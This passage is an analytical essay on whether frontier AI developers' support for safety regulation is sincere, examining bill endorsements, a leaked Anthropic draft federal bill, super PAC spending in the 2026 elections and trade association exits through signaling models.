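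By June 2026 OpenAI supported SB 53, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (OpenAI, 2026). In the public policy agenda it published on June 3, it said that states should align around such laws as a path to a federal one. The federal law it described would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, to evaluate the most capable models and set up a system of independent assessors. CAISI would also monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Once a comprehensive federal framework existed, OpenAI would support preemption of state laws that regulate the same risks.

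OpenAI's support for SB 53 and the RAISE Act revealed little by then, since both had been law for months and the company had to comply whatever it said. A company can even use praise for enacted laws to resist stronger ones, by presenting the enacted laws as the standard other states should match.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is more informative because the bill requires outside evaluations, a requirement California had dropped from SB 53. The endorsement made it harder to argue elsewhere that compulsory evaluations are unworkable.

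The bill under discussion in Massachusetts leaves outside audits optional. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53, along with Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. OpenAI's agenda doesn't mention the Massachusetts bill, and its call for alignment could mean requiring evaluations, as SB 315 does, or leaving them out, as SB 53 does. A Massachusetts legislator who wants to know which OpenAI prefers should ask it about the evaluation clause.

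OpenAI has at least been open about preemption. It states in its agenda that it wants a federal law to displace state laws on frontier safety, so it doesn't gain a reputation for defending those laws while asking Congress to override them.

### The split over liability in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly about Illinois SB 3444. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic told the magazine that it opposed the bill, and it lobbied the sponsor to change or drop it.

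Anthropic's opposition to the bill is more informative than its endorsement of SB 53 because the bill's liability shield would have covered Anthropic too. A developer that cared only about its legal costs would have welcomed the bill, or at least kept quiet while OpenAI argued for it.

Anthropic's lobbying of the sponsor made the shield less likely to pass, and Anthropic would have had no reason to do that if it wanted only the credit for opposing it. This counts against the cynical explanation that Anthropic opposed the shield for the credit, knowing it would still be protected if OpenAI won.

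### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four developers have left less of a record on these bills, and it contains little dissent in favor of stricter rules. None of them appears in the committee's list of positions on SB 53. They may still have taken part, since Google and Meta belonged to associations that lobbied on the bill, and a company can speak to legislators without registering a position. But neither Google nor Meta is listed as disagreeing with those associations.

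Google and Meta both objected to SB 1047 in their own names. In July 2025, Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, while Google agreed to sign it. Open opposition creates no gap between what a company says publicly and what it lobbies for. The companies' objections to SB 1047 were not dissent either, because the associations also opposed the bill.

Microsoft made its clearest statement in September 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Altman and supported licensing for the most advanced models. Like Altman's proposal, his wasn't attached to a bill that was about to pass. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic named Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that already had similar safety practices. If that was right, the bill would have added about as little to their compliance costs as to Anthropic's, and something else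 must explain why they weren't on the list of supporters. They may have feared the precedent, or preferred not to quarrel with their associations.

Musk posted in support of SB 1047, but xAI's record since then is mixed. In July 2025 the company signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code and criticized the rest as harmful to innovation. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. The lawsuit doesn't contradict Musk's post, since one can want safety rules and object to disclosing training data. But it shows that xAI will spend money to fight a law it dislikes, and there is no comparable instance of the company working to get one passed.

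### The draft bill Anthropic didn't publish

Outsiders can compare a company's public statements with its private requests only when the requests become public. This happened to Anthropic on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

In June, Anthropic had already publicly asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports. The draft shows what kind of federal law Anthropic was prepared to offer in exchange.

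The draft bill would have let the government stop a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Politico's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

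The figures match those in SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft instead used them to define when the government may intervene. SB 53 also refers to a "material" risk rather than an imminent one, and covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If an evaluator found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody was known to be trying, the developer would have to address that risk under SB 53, while under the draft its lawyers could argue that the risk wasn't imminent.

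The Commerce Department couldn't have blocked a model on its own authority. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and that no other agency or official could have suspended a model. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

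Independent evaluators would have registered with Commerce and periodically examined developers and their models. Developers could have paid the evaluators, so long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

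### The comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and judged Anthropic's draft much weaker.

One reason was that Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act provided for standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If one evaluator charged $2 million for a thorough examination and another charged $200,000 for a checklist, a developer could choose the checklist and still comply.

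Weak evaluations would also make it harder to block a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would have to convince a skeptical court with whatever that evaluator had found.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, objected that the court had to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He concluded that it would probably be harder for courts to restrict frontier models than it is under existing law.

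The two bills were closer on preemption. Both would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. But Anthropic's draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it did not allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws displaced and the federal rules fixed, only a new act of Congress could have made them stricter.

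Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on developers' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. These provisions bear on Anthropic's sincerity, because a company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to volunteer new rules on its own security. According to Anthropic, the draft also left state common law on liability in place, which is consistent with the company's opposition to the Illinois shield.

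In the draft, Anthropic seems to want federal safety rules but also to fear the government that would apply them. It had reason to be afraid, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, as *Lawfare* recounted in October. Hashim thinks this experience explains the draft, and calls it the work of a company "focused on protecting itself".

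### How Anthropic's account of the draft changed

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. The company's description of the document became more modest over the next seven weeks.

Bot Mutiny reports that a spokesperson at first stood by the bill. The spokesperson said it represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been promoting since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

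Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, presented the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language, shared with a small number of congressional offices. It didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz quotes his reply at length:

- On preemption, Cimino said that Anthropic had wanted any override of state laws to be narrow and to come with a very strong federal standard. It would revise the text to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.
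- On blocking models, he said that the power was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared it to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. The draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls.
- On thresholds, he said that the text followed California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

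Mowshowitz replied that the comparison with workplace safety law favors the critics. That law lets the government ask a court for a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants a similar rule for AI that would let the government take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, though such a power would also expose developers to the kind of abuse that Anthropic fears.

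In December, Amodei went further and said that the draft wasn't meant to be complete, or even to be the starting point for negotiations over a full safety law. He accepted responsibility for the mistakes of packaging the text to look like a finished bill and making its preemption too broad. He also said that he hadn't read it, and that if Anthropic had been seriously pushing to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had done with SB 1047 in California.

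This explanation is plausible, but it helps Anthropic less than it may seem. Legislators usually deal with a company's policy staff, not its chief executive. If the staff can circulate preemption language that the chief executive later calls too broad, a legislator has to discount what either says. Anthropic began to disown that language only after Politico published it.

Amodei also defends the requirement to go to court. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it follow a disciplined process, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous. That could be true, and he is right that a rule that sounds lenient can turn out to be strict. But his argument supports court hearings in general, and is not a reason for the court to give the evaluators no deference or to weigh only the harm of blocking.

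The table compares what Anthropic asked for at different times.

| Issue | In public, mid-2026 | In the private draft | In public, November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override them only with a rigorous federal law | Override laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed |
| Outside evaluation | Testing and audits | Compulsory, by evaluators that certify themselves and that developers can pay | Compulsory, with evaluators working inside the company with access like an employee's |
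| Dangerous models | Testing that can actually stop a release | Commerce must convince a federal court of an imminent risk | Development slows or stops when safety requirements aren't met |
| AI that improves AI | Not part of the framework | Some provisions on automated research | Waiting periods to slow the process |

Amodei says Anthropic has always asked for the same things in private as in public. That is roughly true of evaluations and of giving the government some power to stop a release, but it is not true of preemption, as he implies by admitting that the draft text was too broad. The draft would have displaced Illinois SB 315, which Amodei calls the strongest AI law in the country and says Anthropic played a key part in passing. In exchange, Congress would have got evaluators without licenses.

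The leak therefore suggests that Anthropic had mixed motives. It asked Congress in private for compulsory evaluations, which a company that only pretended to want regulation wouldn't have done. But if it had put strong regulation above its own protection, it would probably have started from the FRONTIER Act and asked for improvements. Compared with having no federal law, the draft offered new safeguards in return for preemption, but its terms were better for developers than those of the bill that Congress was already considering.

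### Promises that legislators can check

The latest and most demanding public position is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken toward them. The essay appeared on November 30, as Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

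The timing has two possible explanations. Amodei says ideas about slowing AI development were too new to include in the earlier draft, and that the company had always planned to ask for more as the technology advanced. But after the election, stricter laws had also become more likely, and supporting them had become a better way to stay on good terms with the people who would write them. Endorsing strict rules would have been more convincing in September, when Anthropic was circulating the weaker ones.

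Amodei has at least made a testable prediction. He wrote in the December post that Anthropic would support what it says it will support, and that this would soon become clear. The company may not draft another bill, but it will endorse or propose amendments to state and federal bills, depending on how well they fit the principles.

The rewritten FRONTIER Act could be an early test, since its planned protection for stricter state laws is close to what Amodei now says he wants. Anthropic could endorse the provision by name before the vote and publish any amendments it sends to congressional offices. Publishing amendments would do a company little harm unless its private requests differed from its public ones.

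## Paying for the other side's campaign

A company can endorse a bill and also pay for the campaign to pass it. Such a payment is usually better evidence that the company wants the bill than an equally large gift to charity, because campaign money makes the bill more likely to pass, which an insincere company would not want.

As in the earlier example of advertisements for a safety bill, suppose a campaign's effect on the bill is worth $10 million to a sincere company and costs an insincere one $10 million. But legislators' trust is now worth $25 million to either company, and either can win it by giving away $20 million.

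| Who receives the $20 million | Sincere company nets | Insincere company nets |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | +$5m | +$5m |
| A campaign that could change the outcome | +$15m | −$5m |
| A campaign that is certain to win or lose | +$5m | +$5m |

Only the gift in the middle row meets the separating condition. By this measure, funding a candidate in a safe seat is no more revealing than funding a hospital wing.

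A legislator should also ask whether the donor controls the group it funds. A company that supplies half of a safety group's budget might persuade the group to drop the demands the company dislikes most. The gift would then hurt an insincere company less than it seems to. However, the effect of campaign money is harder to undo than support for a bill, which a company can withdraw in an afternoon. A member of Congress it helped to elect will serve for at least two years.

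### When spending shows strength rather than sincerity

Political spending can also be informative when everyone knows what the spender wants. In the model in Wolton's *Lobbying, Inside and Out* (2016), everyone knows which groups favor a reform and which oppose it, but not how strong each group is, meaning how cheaply it can lobby. Wolton distinguishes inside lobbying, where groups use contributions and lobbyists to shape a bill's content, from outside lobbying, where they use advertising and grassroots campaigns to affect whether it passes.

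Suppose a politician chooses the scope of a reform, from 0 (no change) to 1 (everything she wants). An opposing group can run an outside campaign, which cuts the reform's chance of passing from 100% to 50% and forces her to spend 0.1 defending it. A weak group would have to spend 0.6 on a campaign to save at most 0.5, so it never runs one, and the politician can safely propose the full reform.

A strong group, for which the campaign costs 0.25, won't fight any reform up to 0.5, because fighting a smaller one would cost more than it saved. If the politician knows the group is strong, she compromises, because she prefers a certain 0.5 to the 0.4 she would get on average by fighting for the full reform.

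A weak group would also pay up to 0.5 for the compromise, so the strong group has to do an amount of inside lobbying that would cost a weak group 0.5. That lobbying costs the strong group only 0.21, and the compromise is worth 0.25 to it, so it lobbies. This works only if the strong group's costs are neither too low nor too high.

| Cost of a campaign to the strong group | Largest reform it would leave alone | What the politician does if she knows it is strong | Can it prove its strength by inside lobbying? |
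|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | Proposes the full reform and fights | No, because proof would gain it nothing |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Settles for 0.5 | Yes. Proof costs 0.21 and is worth 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | Settles for 0.8 | No. Proof would cost 0.13 and is worth 0.10 |

Groups that want the reform face different incentives. A strong supporter that reveals its strength gets a bolder bill, but must then help pay to defend it. In Wolton's separating equilibrium, only weak supporters spend on inside lobbying, to "plead poverty". The published version, *Lobbying, inside and out* (Wolton, 2021), therefore associates inside spending with compromises and outside campaigns with more comprehensive reforms. Real lobbies seem to signal in roughly this way. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* used more than 50,000 annual records of lobbying expenditures in American states and found substantial support for models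 in which lobbies signal by choosing how much to spend.

The distinction matters for AI because some donors' preferences are obvious. Legislators already know that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants light regulation, so they learn from its money how expensive a fight would be. Anthropic's preferences are in doubt, so its money could help legislators judge both what it wants and how expensive a fight would be. A legislator who thinks Anthropic's motives are selfish may still be glad to know that the company will pay for advertisements defending her bill.

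### What Anthropic's $40 million could pay for

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates, and must disclose its donors. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First's super PACs are linked to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors.

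On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. The group's priorities included transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and opposition to federal preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic didn't say whether the money could pay for election campaigns. Journalists assumed that it could, and a headline that day read *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

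They were wrong. In April a spokesperson told the newsletter Transformer that Anthropic had prohibited the use of the donation to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* adds that the company disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law barring political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation on July 21 and wrote that both donations "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level. The whole $40 million therefore went to public education and policy work.

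If the contractor ban explains the restriction, the restriction is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted. It still changes what the gift could accomplish. Advertisements about AI policy may help a bill pass, but they are a slower and less certain way to change Congress than replacing its members, so an insincere company would have less to fear from paying for them.

But the restriction is looser than it sounds. Public First Action recently ran advertisements telling New Jersey voters that the state needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer, and asking them to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". These ads may count as education because they don't tell anyone how to vote. Money is also partly interchangeable. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and had planned to spend $15 million of it on education. If Anthropic pays for the education, the group can move that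 $15 million to elections. Tax rules may make restricted money especially useful. A nonprofit of this type can't make election work its primary activity, so the more it spends on education, the more it can spend on candidates.

Anthropic also let the misunderstanding stand for two months, which is more troubling. Transformer argues that Public First benefited from looking like a well-funded rival to Leading the Future, and suggests that it may have been "a paper tiger". In Wolton's terms, it could pass for a strong group without spending what a strong group would. Anthropic, meanwhile, got credit for joining an election fight even though its money couldn't be spent on it. Both results would have appealed to an insincere company.

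The second gift is better evidence because by July legislators could know exactly what it would and wouldn't pay for, so Anthropic could no longer expect credit for campaign spending. Anthropic still doubled its support for a group that opposed preemption on most terms. The draft bill Politico published in October complicates this, because Anthropic was by then prepared to offer Congress broader preemption than it later defended. But a company that wanted no regulation would be very unlikely to spend another $20 million persuading the public to demand it.

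### Anthropic's chief executive and staff

Executives and employees are separate senders. They can give money their company can't, and they may want things it doesn't.

Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May 2026. The group could spend it on campaigns for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). This was the only money from Anthropic's leadership known to be usable in elections, and it was one-fortieth of what the company gave for education. The donation is evidence of Amodei's views and, since he runs the company, some evidence of what Anthropic will do.

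His employees gave more. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, traced donations by people at the AI laboratories through federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Five Anthropic employees together gave Public First $2.2 million, and a sixth gave $790,000 to another committee that supported Alex Bores, a New York candidate for Congress who wanted AI safety laws. Forty-five Anthropic employees gave a total of $254,000 directly to Bores.

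Employees who own shares in their company act against their own financial interests when they donate to campaigns for laws that would hurt it, so their donations are credible evidence of what they believe. But the same donations make the company's statements a little less credible. They show that many of its staff want regulation, and a company gains more from endorsing safety laws when its staff will reward it for doing so.

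Anthropic also has a conventional committee, AnthroPAC, which it registered in April. Employees fund it voluntarily, up to $5,000 a year each. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that the committee will give to both parties. Many large corporations have such a committee, regardless of their position on regulation, so having one reveals almost nothing about Anthropic's type.

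### OpenAI, its president and its staff

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Rozen's *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz also invests in OpenAI.

OpenAI says it was not responsible for any of this. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), published on June 1, it wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no employee-funded committee. It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It promised to be transparent if its approach changed.

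OpenAI's claim about super PACs is easy to check, and lying about it would be reckless, because a direct gift from the company would appear in their filings. But its stated support for "thoughtful regulation", rigorous testing and strong safety standards was only cheap talk.

OpenAI's claim to have no say in Leading the Future is harder to assess. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any of its organizations and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI also denied funding Build American AI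 and said that Lehane was not currently involved.

Leamer may have been careless. Leading the Future funds his group, and he could have thought of the Brockmans' money as OpenAI's. But if one of the network's executives made that mistake, a legislator could easily make it too. A large personal gift from a company's president can work like a trade association's lobbying, since the company can disown it.

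The public statement also had an audience inside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that employees had complained about the super PAC at a tense meeting with Lehane in May, and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for them. One researcher was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. OpenAI would have had equal reason to calm its employees whether it wanted safety laws or disliked them, so the statement is mainly evidence that its connection to the super PAC had become embarrassing.

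Brockman then decided not to give more. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would donate $50 million in all, with the second half due in early 2026. About ten days after the post, he told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes the message, which became public only when *The New York Times* reported it on September 30.

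Brockman's decision to keep $25 million shows that OpenAI's employees have some power over its leaders, but it was not a costly signal of support for regulation. He kept the money, and he gave the trouble at work as his reason. He had told an interviewer in May that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions, but he didn't say that he had come to favor the laws it opposed. He didn't tell legislators that either, and they can't have been the intended audience for a Slack message. A $25 million gift to Public First would have been much stronger evidence that he had changed his mind.

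In October Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, promising to work with independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders wanted to "pay lip service to regulation". Signing the agreement doesn't show that Brockman wants a law, because a person can welcome voluntary audits and still oppose compulsory ones, and companies sometimes offer voluntary measures to make a law seem unnecessary.

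Some OpenAI employees funded the other side. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them together gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. Mission Local found that a single employee gave $200,000 to a committee supporting Bores, and that 16 employees gave a total of $86,000 to Bores directly. These three sums come to about $500,000, or 2% of the Brockmans' gift. Giving this money probably took more nerve than the Brockmans' gift did, because the donors were opposing their own president in public filings, though Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, points out that such people are hard to replace and presumably feel secure in their jobs.

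The employees' gifts matter to a legislator deciding whether the laws are needed, because people who work on the models every day know more about the risks than she does. The gifts are not direct evidence of what OpenAI's management wants.

Leading the Future moved closer to OpenAI's stated positions in mid-2026. It endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores, a co-author of the bill, and Build American AI endorsed Illinois SB 315 after OpenAI did. Transformer noted the resemblance. The network may have been listening to OpenAI, or it may have read the same opinion polls. Either way, it gave up little by endorsing the bills, because both had already passed.

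### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

Meta is the only one of the six developers known to have put large sums of its own money into super PACs. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported in February that Meta had given $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more committees, one for each party. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $20 million for a fourth committee, which covers California. That would bring the total to $130 million.

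The tracker also shows that by June 2026 Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, and that the committee for California and the one for fighting state bills were dormant. A large unspent balance can still frighten a legislator, and that may be its purpose. Meta's money isn't dissent, because it supports roughly what the industry's associations want, but it leaves little doubt about Meta's position.

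Google and Microsoft don't appear among the named donors to either AI network, but both lobby the federal government. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Microsoft spent $9.4 million, compared with $26.3 million for Meta, the most of any company in any industry. Employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave at least $320,000 in federal races over two years, but $250,000 of that was one engineer's donation to Public First, which doesn't show what Google wants. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has given to the Republican National Committee, according to the advocacy group Tech Oversight, but a party covers too many issues for a donation to it to reveal a view on any AI bill.

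The same problem arises with xAI. America PAC, which Elon Musk founded in 2024, spent $86.7 million on 2026 general election races that had been called by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). That total doesn't show how much of the money was Musk's or whether the spending had anything to do with AI policy. xAI isn't among the named donors to either AI network.

### The Bores race and the retreat

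*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores was running. *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Public First's Democratic arm spent $450,000 supporting Bores in February, after a committee on the other side had spent $1.1 million attacking him. By Stan's count, which is slightly higher than Sledge's, Leading the Future eventually spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

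Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without clearly defeating his policy. Its spending makes more sense as a warning to other legislators that they may face $8 million in attacks if they write an AI bill. In Wolton's model, too, an outside campaign matters mainly as a threat. But Public First's $15 million signaled that such legislators would have help. Its parent group raised another $20 million in ten days at the end of June, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against the attacks, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

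Anthropic's own gifts couldn't go toward Public First's $15 million, although many people credited the company with it. The money that could go toward it included Amodei's $1 million and donations from Anthropic's employees.

The industry's network then pulled back. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still held $34 million. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics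 was clearly not working.

Money alone had turned out to be a poor measure of strength. In Wolton's model, a group's strength depends on how much an outside campaign costs it relative to the campaign's effect, and voters' anger about data centers and jobs had made the industry's campaigns less effective. Legislators therefore had less reason to fear the $34 million in November than in October.

Much of what Leading the Future did spend in the general election went to safe seats. Cryptocurrency super PACs had used the same approach, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how it can inflate a super PAC's win record. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending on candidates who are sure to win may earn their gratitude, but it barely changes who makes the laws, so it doesn't show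 what a donor is willing to risk.

Voters and legislators also can't always tell who is paying, or for what. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. *Beneficiaries*, a database run by White's newsletter Citation Needed, describes Public First's Democratic arm as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates". If people regard all AI money as industry money, a company gets less credit for funding the industry's opponents. That lowers the reward for faking dissent but also makes sincere dissent harder to notice.

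### The sums and the companies' means

Anthropic's $40 million is a lot by Washington standards, 50% more than Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but it was very little for Anthropic. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) valued Anthropic and OpenAI at close to $1 trillion each. At that valuation, $40 million is 0.004% of the company's value, like a $40 donation from a household worth $1 million.

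An insincere company of that size might easily value legislators' trust at more than $40 million, so the price of the gift can't have been much of a deterrent. But the gift's possible effect on the law could have deterred such a company. Suppose strict regulation would cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, or $10 billion. A gift that made such regulation half a percentage point more likely would then cost an insincere company another $50 million in expected losses, which is more than the gift itself. These figures are guesses, and they assume that regulation would hurt Anthropic more than it hurt its competitors.

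Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counts Anthropic among the AI companies and donors trying to buy the policies they prefer. That criticism can be right even if Anthropic is sincere, because a company that wants a law for good reasons can still have too much influence over it.

The gifts are also large compared with trade association dues. If Anthropic paid ITI about the $465,000 a year that Microsoft seems to have paid, $40 million would have covered 86 years of membership. Until it left ITI in September 2026, Anthropic helped fund both sides, but far more of its money went to the side that wanted regulation.

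## Withholding dues and leaving the association

A company that funds a campaign its trade association opposes can still be funding the association's opposition through its dues. To stop, it has to withhold its dues or leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses open to unhappy members of any organization. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of change, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because leaders take complaints more seriously from members who might leave. Hirschman used a third term, loyalty, for the attachment that makes members try voice for a while before leaving.

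### The steps between a complaint and a resignation

| Step | What the company loses | What outsiders see | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting inside | Some goodwill among other members | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Yes, at once |
| Asking that its dues not fund a campaign | Almost nothing | Only what the company chooses to publish | Yes, at once |
| Leaving the board | Influence over the association's positions | A missing name among the directors, and sometimes a reason | Only if other members give the seat back |
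| Suspending dues | Services and a say, for as long as the suspension lasts | An announcement, if the company makes one | Yes, by paying again |
| Resigning | Access, services and all its influence | A missing name among the members, and sometimes a reason | Usually, by rejoining |

The second step, restricting how an association spends a company's dues, is weaker than it sounds. Some large US companies already tell their associations not to spend the companies' dues on elections, and a company could make the same request about a campaign against a bill. But the association can pay for that campaign with other members' dues and spend this company's on rent. The request changes only the association's bookkeeping unless its total budget for the campaign falls.

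A suspension can do more, because the company can name a condition for ending it. In October 2020 the mining company BHP suspended its membership of the Queensland Resources Council, an Australian mining association, over advertisements that urged voters to put the Greens last in a state election. BHP later resumed active membership. Outsiders knew what BHP had objected to, so they could check whether the council ran similar advertisements at the next election.

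### What a resignation costs

A company that resigns from ITI saves about $465,000 a year in dues, if Microsoft's estimated payment is typical of a large developer. If the association's meetings, advice and lobbying on other bills are worth $3 million a year to a member, leaving has a net cost of about $2.5 million a year. A company that secretly opposed the bill in dispute would still leave if doing so earned it legislators' trust worth $15 million.

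A company that leaves an association opposing a bill might still see the bill defeated. The association will carry on with other members' money, and if it wins, a former member benefits as much as a current one. Hirschman observed that nobody can fully leave an organization whose work affects members and non-members alike. A resignation is therefore, in one respect, weaker evidence that a company supports the bill than a gift to the bill's supporters, which helps to pass it.

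An insincere company still loses something by resigning. The association can no longer claim to speak for it, which weakens lobbying that the company secretly wants to succeed. The company also loses its say over which amendments the association requests. Both losses are larger when the member is one of the few that legislators regard as experts on the subject. For example, a frontier AI developer that resigns over an AI bill damages the association's case more than a printer manufacturer would.

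### The US Chamber of Commerce in 2009

In August 2009 an official of the US Chamber of Commerce called for a public trial of the evidence on climate change, comparing it to the 1925 Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution. The House of Representatives had just passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, which the Chamber opposed. In late September three electricity companies, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, announced they were leaving. PG&E's chief executive accused the Chamber of distorting the science. Apple resigned in October with immediate effect, objecting to the Chamber's opposition to federal limits on emissions. Nike gave up its seat on the board but remained a member, saying it could influence policy better from inside.

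The Chamber did not change its position. Early in 2010 it went to court to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The Senate never voted on the House bill. In 2019, ten years after the resignations, the Chamber endorsed US participation in the Paris Agreement, but by then the change had many other possible causes.

PG&E and Exelon also gave up less than it appeared. Both still belonged to the utilities' Edison Electric Institute, which supported climate legislation. A company with a second association that suits it better can afford to leave the first. (Exelon, with its large fleet of nuclear plants, also stood to gain from a price on carbon.)

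### Google and Unilever in 2014

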